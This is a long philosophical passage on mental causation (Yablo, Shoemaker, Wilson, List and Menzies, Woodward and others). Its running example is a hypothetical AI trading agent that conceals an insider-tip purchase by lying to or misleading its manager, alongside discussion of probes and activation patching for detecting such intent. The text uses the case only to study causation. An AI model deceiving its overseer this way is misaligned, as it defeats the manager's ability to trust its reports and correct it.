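If the trading agent's intent is a cause but isn't identical to a pattern of activations, the two must be related closely enough that they don't compete as causes. A scarlet patch is also red, for example, and nobody thinks that its being scarlet prevents its redness from causing anything. In 1992 Stephen Yablo proposed that a mental state is related to its physical realizer, the lower-level state in virtue of which it is present, as red is related to scarlet. Jessica Wilson and Sydney Shoemaker then proposed that such pairs don't compete because the less specific member has some of the more specific member's causal powers and no others.

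### Red and scarlet

Red is a determinable and scarlet is one of its determinates. The logician W. E. Johnson introduced both terms in 1921. A property P is a determinate of a property Q if being P is a specific way of being Q. The terms are relative, since red is also a determinate of color.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* lists the features that philosophers usually ascribe to the relation. Whatever is scarlet must be red, but a red thing might be burgundy instead. Whatever is red must be a particular shade of red, and it can't be two shades all over at the same time. The shades differ in color, along the dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness, so we can compare them. On the traditional definition, a human being is an animal that is also rational, but we can't get scarlet by adding an independent property to red.

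Yablo's example of a pigeon called Sophie shows why determinables and determinates don't seem to compete as causes. Sophie has learned to peck at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet is enough to make her peck, but it would be absurd to conclude that its being red is irrelevant. Sophie's cousin Alice pecks only at scarlet things. A scarlet patch will make either bird peck, but a red patch is only sure to make Sophie peck, because it might be burgundy. So scarlet seems to have all of red's causal powers and more.

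### Yablo's proposal

Yablo extends this model to minds because mental states and their realizers show the same one-way dependence. If the agent's intent supervenes on its activations and is multiply realizable, the activations guarantee the intent, but the same intent could occur with different activations, just as anything scarlet is red but a red thing can be another shade.

In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo describes a mental state as an "intensive" part of the physical one. The Battle of the Bulge is part of the Second World War because it is what remains when we confine the war to certain places and times. Socrates' drinking the hemlock is instead an intensive part of his guzzling it. Both happened in the same place at the same time, but more had to be true for him to guzzle the hemlock than to drink it. Yablo says that such wholes exceed their parts in strength,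 not size. On this view, an agent's intent is what we get by dropping some of the requirements a state must meet to be a specific pattern of activations.

Yablo accepts that determination requires more than one-way dependence. Being red and round guarantees being red, and not the reverse, but it isn't a specific way of being red. Yablo's fuller account compares the essences of events, meaning the properties without which they could not have occurred. One event determines another if its essence includes everything in the other's essence and something more.

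### Two patterns need not differ in intent

Douglas Ehring, Eric Funkhouser and Sven Walter object that realizers lack an important feature of determinates. Scarlet and burgundy are different colors, but multiple realization was supposed to mean that two realizers of an intent need not be different intents.

The feature from the discussion of Kim, which had strength 3 for both (2, 4, 0) and (6, 0, 0), illustrates the objection. "Strength between 2 and 4" is a determinable, and "strength 3" is one of its determinates. But the two lists of activations don't differ in strength, so they look like realizers of strength 3 rather than determinates of it. Funkhouser models a determinable as a space whose axes are the ways its determinates can differ. Determinates are smaller regions of the space, and the most specific ones are single points. The two lists are at the same point on the strength axis,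 and that point contains no smaller regions that could be determinates of strength 3.

Funkhouser applies this to beliefs. A belief could be fully specific in its content and degree of confidence and still have many possible realizers. Likewise, we could specify exactly what the agent means to hide, from whom and for how long, without determining any of its activations.

There are other mismatches. Two shades can't cover the same patch, but a person could have two neural bases for one mental state at once, as Harbecke points out in *Mental Causation and the New Compatibilism* (2013). Similarly, a network might contain two patterns, either of which would be enough for the intent. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) claims that no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable, presumably leaving aside nested ones such as red and color. But a single activation pattern might realize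 both the intent to hide the trade and the belief that the manager is strict.

Wilson (2009), in *Determination, realization and mental causation*, answers the main objection with an example from color science. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can match in hue, saturation and brightness. Wilson takes these matching colors, called metamers, to be different specific kinds of one color, which would mean that color also varies along physical dimensions that ordinary color comparisons ignore. Which dimensions count would then depend on the science. Psychologists could treat two activation patterns as exactly the same intent, while researchers who study activations could treat them as two specific ways of having it.

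This reply depends on a contestable reading of metamers. One could instead say that the two lights have the same color and differ only in what produces it. Wilson mentions a similar alternative, on which a metamer is a color combined with a separate physical property, and replies that nothing in color science motivates it. The alternative seems more natural for activations. The feature's strength is 3 for both lists, so it would be odd to say that they differ in strength.

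Harbecke defends Yablo differently, arguing that he never needed the relation Johnson described. In Yablo's own example, a microphysical state guarantees a temperature of 95° Celsius, although nobody could discover this by analyzing the concept of temperature. According to Harbecke, Yablo cares about the relation between the essences of events and uses colors only to introduce it. This reading protects Yablo from most of the mismatches, but it also weakens his case, because the less an intent and its activations resemble red and scarlet, the less we can learn from Sophie's pecking about whether they compete.

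### Kinds of deception and realizers of deception

In AI models, the determinates of deceiving are easy to confuse with its realizers, because both sound like "different ways of deceiving". The trading agent could deceive its manager by denying that it knew about the merger, or by leaving the purchase out of a summary of the day's trades. Successful lies and misleading omissions are determinates of deceiving, or at least close to it, because they differ in how the deceiver deceives. Two activation patterns that underlie the same denial, in two versions of the model, are realizers of deceiving. The agent deceives in the same way with either pattern, and the manager could not tell them apart.

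Strictly, lying might be more like a species of deception than a determinate of it. We can define a successful lie as a deception that is also an assertion the speaker disbelieves, much as we define a human being as an animal that is also rational. But philosophers extend determination to actions, and nothing in this section depends on whether lying is a species or a determinate.

The difference between kinds and realizers affects what experiments can show. If a probe trained on lies misses misleading omissions, that isn't yet evidence that deception is multiply realized, because the probe may have picked up something specific to lying. To look for multiple realization, researchers would have to compare the same kind of deception across models or across checkpoints of one model. The refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found came from different kinds of refusal, so the differences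 between them may also reflect the kinds and not different realizers of a single state.

### One power, two properties

The subset view makes the same point as the pigeon example in terms of causal powers. For Wilson, a power is a property's contribution to producing a certain type of effect in certain circumstances. A physical property P realizes a mental property M when M's powers are a non-empty proper subset of P's, so P has every power M has and at least one more. Shoemaker adds that P must not be a conjunctive property with M as a conjunct.

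Pain is the usual example. In *The Subset View of Realization*, Towl supposes that the firing of C-fibers, a type of nerve fiber, realizes pain in human beings. Pain causes wincing and makes people avoid whatever hurt them. C-fiber firing has these effects too, but it can also send a current through an electrode or cause a cell to take up a biological tracer. Pain doesn't have those additional powers, and a creature with a different nervous system could be in pain without them.

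Shoemaker at first held that every realized property is a determinable of its realizers. By 2007 he treated determination as only one case of realization. The subset view therefore doesn't require intents to be determinables, and it can be true even if Funkhouser and Walter are right about color.

The view answers the exclusion argument by denying that there are two exercises of power. When Sophie pecks at the scarlet triangle, a single power operates, and the triangle has it both in virtue of being red and in virtue of being scarlet. Bennett compares this to two people who pay a bridge toll with one five-dollar bill from a shared piggy bank, so that both have paid but the toll has been paid only once. Shoemaker compares it to a firing squad's salvo in which only Jones's shot hits the victim. We can say that the salvo killed the victim and that Jones's shot did, without supposing that the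 death had two causes.

Kim accepted a principle that comes close to this. According to his causal inheritance principle, when a physical state realizes a mental property on some occasion, that instance's powers are identical with powers of the physical state. He took this to show that the mental property has no powers of its own. Towl uses the principle to argue against exclusion. If the power the intent exercises is numerically the same as one the activations exercise, then the intent isn't a second cause for the activations to exclude.

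### The powers of one activation state

Just after the trading agent makes the purchase, before the manager has asked anything, the network has activations stored at the tokens that record the purchase. Attention heads at later positions can read these activations, which can therefore still affect the agent's answers. Their causal powers depend on the network's weights, so the same activation values might have different effects in another network.

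The table lists a few of the powers that this state, labelled A, might have. They are illustrative, since nobody has drawn up such a list for a real model.

| | Circumstances | What state A contributes to | Power of "intends to hide the trade"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager asks whether the agent knew about the merger | A denial | Yes |
| 2 | The manager asks for a summary of the day's trades | A summary that omits the purchase | Yes |
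| 3 | The manager reads the tip aloud before asking | An excuse instead of a flat denial | Yes |
| 4 | The manager asks whether the agent knew about the merger | An answer that begins with "No" and not "I did not" | No |
| 5 | The manager asks whether the agent knew about the merger | A probability of 0.83 for "No" and not 0.82 | No |
| 6 | A researcher applies a particular probe | A score above the probe's threshold | No |

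Suppose a later checkpoint of the model is in state B. This state would also lead the model to deny the trade, omit it from a summary, and switch to an excuse if the manager already had the tip. But the denial would begin with "I did not", and the old probe doesn't respond to B. A and B share powers 1 to 3 and differ in the rest. On the subset view, both can realize the intent, because each has all of the intent's powers and some others.

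The third power distinguishes the intent from a habit of denial. An agent that answers "No" to every question about wrongdoing would have the first power, but it would still say "No" after the manager had read out the tip. A realistic list of the intent's powers would be much longer and would include what the agent does when it has several ways to keep the manager from finding out.

When the manager asks about the merger, power 1 operates. State A and the intent both have that power, so on this view both are causes of the denial. The intent isn't a cause of the 0.83, which fits the earlier guess about how people would judge the case.

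### Whether the intent is dispensable

Carl Gillett and Bradley Rives argued in 2005 that there are no determinables. On their view, we should posit only the properties needed to account for the powers of things, and the determinates already account for all of them. If the triangle is scarlet, it has every power that redness would give it, so treating redness as a further property would count those powers twice.

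The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and Rives debated the argument on a blog, in *Do Determinables Exist? (2)*. Piccinini replied that if a property is nothing more than its powers, and the determinable's powers are some of the determinate's, then nothing is counted twice. The same holds if a property is more than its powers, as long as the determinable is still part of the determinate. Rives had pointed out that this does not answer the argument from simplicity, because we can account for all of a thing's powers by listing its determinates, but not by listing its determinables.

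For a single state of a single network, Rives seems to be right. Once we have the full list of state A's powers, adding "and it intends to hide the trade" doesn't lengthen the list. Towl defends realized properties on the ground that they capture what distinct systems have in common. State A explains why the first checkpoint would omit the purchase from a summary, and state B explains why the second would, but neither explains why the two checkpoints are alike in this. To explain that, we have to mention the powers that A and B share and leave out the others. Towl admits that this can make M look like a product of how we classify things. But a researcher who wants to know whether a finding about one model will hold for the next has a practical reason to ask what the two models share.

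### Having a power and being the cause

The realizer has every power that the intent has. If having the power to produce an effect in the right circumstances is enough to be a cause of it, then the realizer causes whatever the intent causes, and the intent may seem redundant. Schroer (2011), in *Can determinable properties earn their keep?*, thinks that both sides move too quickly from having a power to being the cause. Shoemaker's critics assume that any property with the relevant power counts as a cause. Shoemaker assumes that the cause must also be proportional to the effect, which roughly means that it doesn't include too much that is irrelevant to the effect. Schroer argues that we can't settle the matter without saying what causation is.

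Schroer considers a building that would collapse in any earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, and that falls in a 5.4 earthquake. If causation is counterfactual dependence, the cause is whatever the effect would not have happened without. The collapse depended on the earthquake's being at least 5 but not on its being exactly 5.4, because the building would also have fallen at 5.3 or 5.5. The cause is therefore the determinable (a magnitude of at least 5) rather than the determinate (exactly 5.4). But Schroer argues that on this conception there was no exclusion problem to begin with, since one effect can depend on several things without their competing to produce it. If causation is instead production, such as the transfer of energy, the 5.4 earthquake caused the collapse by supplying enough energy, even though a slightly weaker one would have done so too. Both the determinable and the determinate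 then qualify as causes, and the worry about overdetermination returns. Schroer concludes that the subset view is pointless on the first account and fails on the second, which is the one he favors.

Both halves of this verdict are less damaging to the trading agent's intent than they sound. If causation is dependence, the denial probably doesn't depend on the exact activations, since slightly different ones would also have led to "No", but it may well depend on the intent. The subset view would then be unnecessary because the intent would count as a cause without it. If causation is production, Schroer worries that the effect receives what it needs twice. But an earthquake of magnitude "exactly 5.4" is also "at least 5", and it releases its energy only once. On Wilson's version of the view, the determinable and the determinate share the very same power, so they make only one contribution.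 In a note added in 2014, Schroer regretted not discussing Wilson's work in the paper.

Brian McLaughlin raises another objection. He thinks Shoemaker's account of mental causation depends less on his definition of realization than on two further assumptions: that certain physical properties entail mental ones but not the reverse, and that causes must be proportional to their effects. McLaughlin thinks Shoemaker doesn't explain why the entailment holds, and suspects that proportionality is a guide to giving good explanations, not a condition on causes.

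Pineda and Vicente raise a related problem in *Shoemaker's analysis of realization*. The definition allows a mental property's powers to occur without the rest of a physical realizer's powers. The comparison with the firing squad makes the problem worse, because the salvo killed the victim in virtue of Jones's shot, and Jones could have fired alone. If the mental is to the physical as Jones's shot is to the salvo, then the physical depends on the mental, which is the opposite of what Shoemaker wanted. He could stipulate that mental powers never occur without a larger set of physical ones, but Pineda and Vicente regard this as ad hoc.

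This is a serious objection to a general theory of mind and body. It matters less for the trading agent, because nobody doubts that whatever states the agent has depend on its network and the text it reads. McLaughlin's question about entailment is harder to set aside. If a network has powers 1 to 3, does it follow that it intends to hide the trade? That follows only if the intent is nothing over and above such powers.

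### Intents that depend on more than activations

Pineda and Vicente give a reason to doubt that it is. An intent's content is what it is about, in this case a particular purchase and a particular manager. On several leading theories, what a state is about depends partly on what causes it, or on what learning or natural selection has shaped it to respond to. These theories are meant to allow for misrepresentation, which would be impossible if a state represented whatever triggered it. If such a theory is correct, two states could have the same effects in all circumstances and still differ in content.

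In 2007 Shoemaker held that properties have backward-looking powers, which concern how they can come about, as well as forward-looking powers, which concern their effects. This conflicts with the subset view, which requires red's powers to be a subset of scarlet's. Anything that can make a patch scarlet can make it red, but a coat of burgundy paint makes it red and not scarlet, so red has more backward-looking powers than scarlet. Similarly, the agent might come to have its intent through a rule in its prompt, a threat from the manager or a habit from training, and only some of these would lead to exactly state A. McLaughlin pointed out that the realizer would then no longer guarantee the property it realizes, because having all the members of a set guarantees having all the members of its subsets but not of its supersets. Shoemaker later went back to forward-looking powers alone.

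Adding the network's training history to the realizer doesn't solve the problem either. The trained network discussed earlier and its chance-made duplicate have the same forward-looking powers. If we distinguish properties only by such powers, either both networks intend something or neither does.

Yablo accepts that what a person believes or wants can depend on things outside the person, but he denies that this prevents beliefs and desires from being causes. In an example he borrows from W. V. Quine, a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto that roof. Countless physiological states would count as wanting this, and no manageable anatomical description covers them all, but they share a relation to the roof. A state defined by that relation may therefore be a better candidate for the cause than any state defined by the cat's anatomy alone. If Yablo is right, the agent's intent could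 be a cause even if its activations don't determine what it intends, but the subset view would not explain why it is one.

A defender of the subset view can fall back on the more modest claim that State A would realize an inner state with powers 1 to 3. This state would help cause the denial both in a real brokerage and in a simulation where no shares changed hands. Whether it also counts as an intent to hide a purchase would depend on further facts about training or the environment, which would affect what we may call the state but not what the agent does next.

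### Causal standing is easy to come by

On the subset view, if the agent has the intent and the intent's powers are among those of the agent's activations, the intent can be a cause of the denial even though the activations are sufficient for the denial. Bennett points out that a reply to Kim doesn't need to establish that much. She also notes that the view relies on treating powers as countable things that can form sets, which some philosophers would reject.

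Even if we grant all this, causal standing doesn't set the intent apart from far less interesting properties. The six powers in the table have 62 non-empty proper subsets. One contains only powers 4 and 6, so a state could have the "property" of favoring "No" over "I did not" and setting off a certain probe. If every such subset is a property, this one has the same causal standing as the intent. Paolini Paoletti (2024), in *Not So Weak Emergence*, asks why only certain subsets of a lower-level feature's powers correspond to a higher-level feature, and finds Wilson's answer unsatisfactory.

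Towl suggests that the subsets worth recognizing are projectible, meaning that finding some of their powers in a new case gives us reason to expect the others. Powers 1 to 3 might pass this test. If an agent denies a trade and leaves it out of summaries, we might expect it to change its story once the manager has the tip. By contrast, we wouldn't expect a preference for "No" to come with a high score on a particular probe in the next model. But whether powers 1 to 3 occur together across models is an empirical question that researchers could investigate without using the word "intent".

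A non-mental property can be a cause in the same way. "A denial direction is active" might describe a property with only power 1, and that property would be as much a cause of the denial as the intent is. Wilson accepts that a property realized in this way has no powers that its realizer lacks. So if "it meant to hide the trade" explains the denial better than a list of activations does, the improvement would have to come from leaving out powers 4 to 6. We can't determine from the subset relation whether leaving them out makes an explanation better.

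## Proportionality and the case for the coarser cause

Proportionality requires a cause to include what mattered to the effect and leave out what did not. Many details of the trading agent's internal state made no difference to whether it denied the trade. So if causes must be proportional to their effects, the exact activations are too detailed to be the cause of the denial, and the intent to hide the trade may have about the right level of detail. The coarse state would then exclude the fine one as the cause, reversing the exclusion argument.

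### What made Sophie peck

Yablo's pigeon Sophie, who has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, pecks at a scarlet target. We could say that the target's red color caused her to peck, or that its scarlet color did. *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes two claims that Yablo makes about this. The weaker claim is that citing red is better. The stronger is that only red caused the pecking, and scarlet did not. Citing scarlet fails to convey that Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red too.

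Yablo makes this precise with the notion of screening off. One state screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred if the first had been present without the second. A cause must screen off whatever it is part of, and none of its own parts may screen it off. In Yablo's intensive sense of "part", being red is part of being scarlet. Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet, so being red screens off being scarlet. She would not have pecked if it had been colored but not red, so being colored does not screen off being red.

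The trading agent's intent also seems proportional to its denial. If the agent had meant to hide the trade but had been in a slightly different activation state, it would presumably still have denied knowing about the merger. The intent is specific enough, too. Meaning to hide the trade involves having some attitude toward it, but merely having an attitude would not explain the denial, because an agent that was proud of the trade might have answered "Yes".

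### Difference-makers

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, define a cause as something that makes a difference. F makes a difference to G if two things hold in all relevantly similar situations:

- if F is present, G is present;
- if F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose that a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more, and that a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" is too broad a description of the cause, because 100 mg would not have worked, and "exactly 150 mg" is too narrow, because the patient would also have recovered on 200 mg.

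List and Menzies's main example is a monkey's intention to reach for a target. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes such plans. A program used the firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate, so many firing patterns can realize one intention. List and Menzies argue that if the monkey's actual pattern had been absent, another would have realized the same intention and the monkey would still have reached. The intention, rather than the exact firing pattern, therefore made a difference to the reaching.

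List and Menzies generalize this into a theorem. A causal relation is realization-insensitive if the effect would still occur under some small changes in the coarse state's realizer. When a coarse state makes a difference to an effect and the relation is realization-insensitive, the realizer does not make a difference to that effect, a result they call downwards exclusion. If every small change in the realizer would have prevented the effect, the coarse state and its realizer can both be difference-makers. The realizer can also exclude the coarse state, as Kim thought it always did. For a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet, the target's being scarlet makes a difference and its being red does not, because the bird would ignore many red targets. Which of these holds for a given system is an empirical question.

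Kim could reply that he meant causes that produce their effects, not causes that make a difference to them. List and Menzies answer that nobody has said clearly enough what production is. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, separates two exclusion principles. On the first, a sufficient cause excludes whatever supervenes on it from causing the same effect; on the second, a state and its realizer can't both be causes of that effect. The principles aren't equivalent, because a state can be sufficient for an effect without making a difference to it, as the exact firing pattern was.

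### What to put in place of the pattern

The verdict on the monkey depends on what would have occurred in place of the actual firing pattern. List and Menzies assume that the nearest alternatives are other realizers of the same intention, and they let context determine which situations count as similar. With a network, researchers have to choose the alternative themselves, and different choices give different verdicts.

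They could add a little noise to the agent's activations. If the agent still denied the trade, the exact pattern of activations made no difference. Or they could patch in activations from a run in which the firm allowed such trades and the agent admitted to having the tip. If the agent then answered "Yes", the original pattern did make a difference, compared with that alternative. Ablation compares the original pattern with a state that may be unlike anything the network normally computes. So the noise result supports only the claim that small changes to the mechanism would not have mattered. It would be misleading to conclude from it that the intent caused the denial and the mechanism did not.

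Downwards exclusion is also a problem only for very detailed mechanistic descriptions. A less detailed one, such as "a denial direction is active", can pass the difference-making test as easily as "it meant to hide the trade".

### When the details stop mattering

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, defends a weaker version of proportionality. Scarlet passes the basic interventionist test for being a cause of Sophie's pecking, because changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop her. But citing scarlet leaves out how she responds to other reds. Among true causal claims about the same effect, we should prefer those that more fully represent what the effect depends on.

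This doesn't yet favor coarse descriptions. A chart that listed every shade and recorded whether Sophie pecks at it would represent everything that "red" represents. Woodward accepts this and says only that the chart is less economical. Conditional irrelevance entitles us to use the coarse variable, which means that once we fix its value, further changes in the finer variables make no difference to the effect. If the target is red, its shade doesn't affect whether Sophie pecks.

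Conditional irrelevance requires more than multiple realization. The activation patterns are irrelevant given the intent only if all those that realize it have the same effect on the answer. Woodward allows for approximate cases, in which the details matter only rarely or only outside a certain range. For instance, given a gas's temperature, pressure and volume, almost all arrangements of its molecules lead to the same large-scale behavior. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff pointed out that without this kind of irrelevance, engineers would have to model a bulldozer's quarks. Some systems may lack it, and no coarse explanation will work for them.

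Woodward claims only that a coarse explanation is no worse than a fine one we could actually write down, when conditional irrelevance holds. But he insists that an explanation has to show what depends on what. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved. An explanation may have been implicit in the theory, but nobody had produced it. Language models present a similar problem. Researchers can find out what a model would do with almost any input by running it, but this is closer to doing another experiment than to explaining the result. They still have to work out which differences between runs matter.

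Woodward's other standard is stability, or whether a causal relation would still hold if background conditions changed. The philosopher David Lewis imagined writing a letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The disappointed rival moves to another city, marries there and has descendants, one of whom eventually dies. That death depends on the letter, but so many small changes would have broken the connection that we hesitate to say the letter caused it. The trading agent's intent is a stable cause if it leads the agent to conceal its purchase however the manager words the question. If a slight rewording made the agent confess, the intent-level explanation would lose much of its value, even if it were true of the original conversation.

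### Eight activation patterns

A numerical example shows what a coarse description can lose. Suppose that just before the agent answers, its network is always in one of eight equally frequent activation patterns. Four of them realize the state "set to conceal" and four don't. The pattern affects how probable a denial is, but no pattern guarantees one.

In a uniform network, the probability of a denial is 0.9 under each concealing pattern and 0.1 under each of the others. Half of all runs end in a denial, so before we know anything about the network's state, our uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. Once we know whether the agent is set to conceal, the remaining uncertainty is

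−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits.

The intent variable therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the denial. The exact pattern also carries 0.531 bits, because knowing it would leave us with the same probability of 0.9 or 0.1. But it takes 3 bits to specify one of eight patterns and only 1 bit to say whether the agent is set to conceal. The details of the pattern are conditionally irrelevant because the 2 additional bits add no information about the denial.

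In a mixed network, one concealing pattern gives a denial with probability 0.6 and the other three with probability 1. One non-concealing pattern gives a denial with probability 0.4 and the other three never do. The average denial probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1, so the intent variable still carries 0.531 bits. The exact pattern now determines the answer in six of the eight cases and leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty in each of the other two. The average remaining uncertainty is 2/8 × 0.971 ≈ 0.243 bits, so the pattern carries 0.757 bits, which is 0.226 more than the intent variable.

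A third description would sort the mixed network's patterns into those that always lead to a denial, those that never do, and the two that sometimes do. The table shows how the same three groups perform in both networks.

| Description | Bits needed to state it | Information about the denial, uniform network | Information about the denial, mixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent is set to conceal | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
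| Which of the three groups the pattern is in | At most 2 | 0.398 | 0.750 |
| Exact pattern | 3 | 0.531 | 0.757 |

In the mixed network, the three groups capture nearly everything that the exact pattern does, and the description is shorter. But the middle group combines a concealing pattern with a non-concealing one, so the grouping doesn't match whether the network intends to conceal. To rename the groups "firmly set to conceal", "wavering" and "firmly open", and treat them as degrees of one intent, we would need evidence from other behavior that the two middle patterns belong together.

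The exact pattern determines whether the agent is set to conceal, so the intent variable can carry at most as much information as the pattern. Any advantage the intent variable has must come from something else, such as brevity. The result also depends on how often each pattern occurs. If the two uncertain patterns almost never occurred, the intent variable would do nearly as well as the exact pattern, even in the mixed network. The figures measure causal influence only if researchers set the patterns themselves, because an observed correlation could have a common cause. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) builds on earlier work by Paul Griffiths and colleagues to develop a general measure of proportionality.

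*Autonomy generalised* develops Woodward's idea to allow for partial autonomy, where some lower-level details matter and others don't. The mixed network is an example. Given that the agent is set to conceal, it matters whether the network is in the 0.6 pattern, but not which of the other three patterns it is in. Woodward expects something similar in psychology, where facts about neurons are probably relevant to behavior even given a person's psychological states. If they are, an explanation that combines both will be better than a purely psychological one.

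### Why it denied and why it said "No"

How well a description explains also depends on what we want explained. So far we have asked why the agent denied the trade rather than admitting it. Suppose that in the uniform network, two of the concealing patterns lead to denials that begin with "No" and the other two to denials that begin with "I did not". Knowing that the agent was set to conceal and that it denied the trade still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about how the denial began. Knowing the exact pattern removes that uncertainty. So the intent explains the denial as well as the pattern does, but it doesn't explain the choice of words at all.

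List and Menzies note that causal claims usually involve a contrast of this kind, even when nobody states it. "The dose cured the patient" means that this dose rather than a lower one led to recovery rather than continued illness. People who disagree about whether intent explains a model's answer may have different contrasts in mind. A manager wants to know why the agent did not own up. A researcher comparing two checkpoints may want to know why one of them stopped saying "No" and started saying "I did not", and the intent does not help explain that change.

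### Scarlet, cyan and tickling

Franklin-Hall objects that proportionality alone can't determine which variables to use. An earlier version of Woodward's principle required, roughly, that different values of the cause go with different values of the effect. A variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, meets this requirement perfectly, because Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. But we learn almost nothing from it about what she pecks at.

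Activation patching can involve a variable like this. A researcher swaps activations between one deceptive run and one honest run and finds that the answer changes. The answer matches the activations perfectly, but the experiment has tested only two of an enormous number of states. It doesn't show whether the answer depended on an intent, on a denial direction or on some peculiarity of those two runs. Under Woodward's revised principle, "red or not red" is better than the scarlet–cyan variable because it represents more of what the pecking depends on. But this comparison helps only if someone has already thought of the better variable.

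Another remedy is to require that a variable's values cover all the possibilities. Franklin-Hall argues that this makes causes too broad. Suppose that Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her chin or stimulates her cerebellum. The variable that best matches her pecking is then "red target, tickling or stimulation". In Franklin-Hall's view, combining proportionality with full coverage leads us to lump every possible cause into one, which gives far too little information about what actually happened. The trading agent's denial has a similar lumped cause, namely that the agent meant to hide the trade, answers "No" to every accusation, or was being steered by a researcher. This fits denials better than the intent does, because it also covers denials that have nothing to do with hiding a trade.

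Woodward replies that the lumped cause combines several variables. An experimenter can change the target's color without tickling the pigeon, and a blindfold would block the effect of color but not of tickling. A single variable can't represent cases where one route fails and another still works. Scarlet and burgundy, however, are values of one variable, because a target can't be both shades all over, so we may group them under "red".

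We can apply the same test to "set to conceal". If the four concealing patterns are alternative states of the same activations, we may group them. But if they are separate mechanisms that could operate together and that researchers could switch off one at a time, we should represent them separately, and "intent" would lump them together in the way that worries Franklin-Hall.

Woodward's reply doesn't rule out every artificial grouping. Suppose we group exactly those activation patterns that make a denial likely and call the group "disposed to deny". The patterns are all values of one variable, and if we draw the boundary well, no other division of them into two groups will predict denials better. Yet "it denied the trade because it was disposed to deny it" explains very little. An intent may explain more because it should also account for the agent's other ways of hiding the trade, and there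 is no reason to expect a group chosen to fit denials to do the same.

### Can interventionists reject exclusion?

Michael Baumgartner has argued that interventionism rules out intents as causes, even though it seems well suited to defending them. To test whether the intent caused the denial, a researcher must change the intent in a way that affects the answer only through the intent. But the intent can't change unless the activations do, and the activations also affect the answer independently of the intent. So no proper intervention on the intent is possible, and by interventionist standards the intent causes nothing. *Mental causation interventionism probabilistic supervenience* (Gebharter, 2024) develops what it takes to be the strongest argument of this kind.

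Weslake answers by amending the definition of an intervention. Two variables can appear in the same causal model only if they can be set independently. If the activations necessitate the intent, nobody can change the intent while holding the activations fixed, so the two do not belong in one model. An intervention on the intent then has to avoid only the other routes to the answer that appear in models containing the intent. The activations appear in no such model, so they do not count as an uncontrolled confounder.

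Weslake defends the amendment partly by pointing out that scientists don't control for a property's realizers when they test whether the property is a cause. Baumgartner's requirement would also mean that nothing ever counts as a cause, because every variable has others that are logically tied to it, and we would have to hold all of those fixed. Under the amendment, an intent still counts as a cause only if changing it changes the answer. The amendment doesn't help dualists, because on their view mental and physical variables can appear together in a model, and if the physical ones are sufficient for behavior, the mental ones will make no further difference.

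This defense assumes that the activations alone determine what the agent intends. If the agent's training history or surroundings also play a part, the activations and the intent can appear in one causal model. If we change the history while holding the activations fixed, the intent may change, but the answer doesn't. If we hold the history fixed and change the intent by changing the activations, the answer may change. Interventionists can still count the intent as a cause of the denial, because they require only that it be a cause in one acceptable model.

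Weslake thinks this makes it too easy to be a cause. What a pocket calculator's internal states mean depends on their physical properties and on how people interpret them. If we hold the interpretation fixed and change the physical states, we change both what the states mean and what the display shows. By the same reasoning, the meanings would cause what the display shows, but Weslake, following Rescorla, assumes they don't. Interventionists can't simply forbid this reasoning, because it gives the right result in other cases. For example, the presence of air helps a match to light, even though only the oxygen matters. Weslake concludes that interventionists may reject exclusion but have yet to explain why minds are not like calculators.

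The problem is pressing for language models because "set to conceal" could be only a label that observers attach to certain activations, as they attach "7" to a state of the calculator. Steering or patching those activations would then change both the label and the answer, which is also what we would see if the intent caused the answer. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show by itself that the intent is more than a label.

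Yablo is less worried by causes that depend on the surroundings. The usual objection is that the inner state would have had the same effect without those surroundings, and so screens off the intent. Yablo replies that proportionality requires only that a cause not be screened off by its own parts. Requiring that no rival screen it off would leave hardly any causes. If it were a coin toss whether one candidate screened off another, the chance that no candidate qualified would be 56% with two candidates and 98% with five.

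He also describes cases in which an effect depends on a match between a person's state and the world. For example, someone wins a game show because their beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. The particular beliefs matter less, because the person would still have won with different questions or different facts about snacks. Similarly, suppose the trading agent spends weeks concealing whatever its manager has not yet found out. Its success may depend on having an accurate picture of what the manager knows each day. We can't determine from activations alone whether that picture is accurate.

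### Better explanations without better causes

Proportionality may be a condition on causes or only a virtue of explanations. List and Menzies build it into their definition of a cause, which is how they reach downwards exclusion. McDonnell (2016) calls this a bug and argues that proportionality can't rescue mental causes from exclusion. An example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober shows why the condition looks too strong. Suppose Y is 6 when X is 3 or 22, and takes other values otherwise. If X was in fact 3, its value was more specific than it had to be, since Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22. Yet it would be absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6.

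For Woodward, proportionality is a virtue that explanations have to different degrees. On this view, the exact activations and the intent can both be causes of the denial. This seems more plausible, partly because it lets us accept that changing the activations changed the answer. It also means that proportionality can't settle whether the intent is a cause. A defender of intent has to answer the exclusion argument in some other way, as Weslake's amendment tries to do.

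Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit separate explaining from causing even further. When boiling water cracks a sealed glass flask, one molecule might have had the momentum that broke a particular bond in the glass. The water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule or other would have enough momentum to do this. On their account, the temperature "programs for" the cracking without being efficacious in producing it. They compare the temperature to a computer program, which ensures that the hardware goes through suitable physical steps but does none of the physical work itself.

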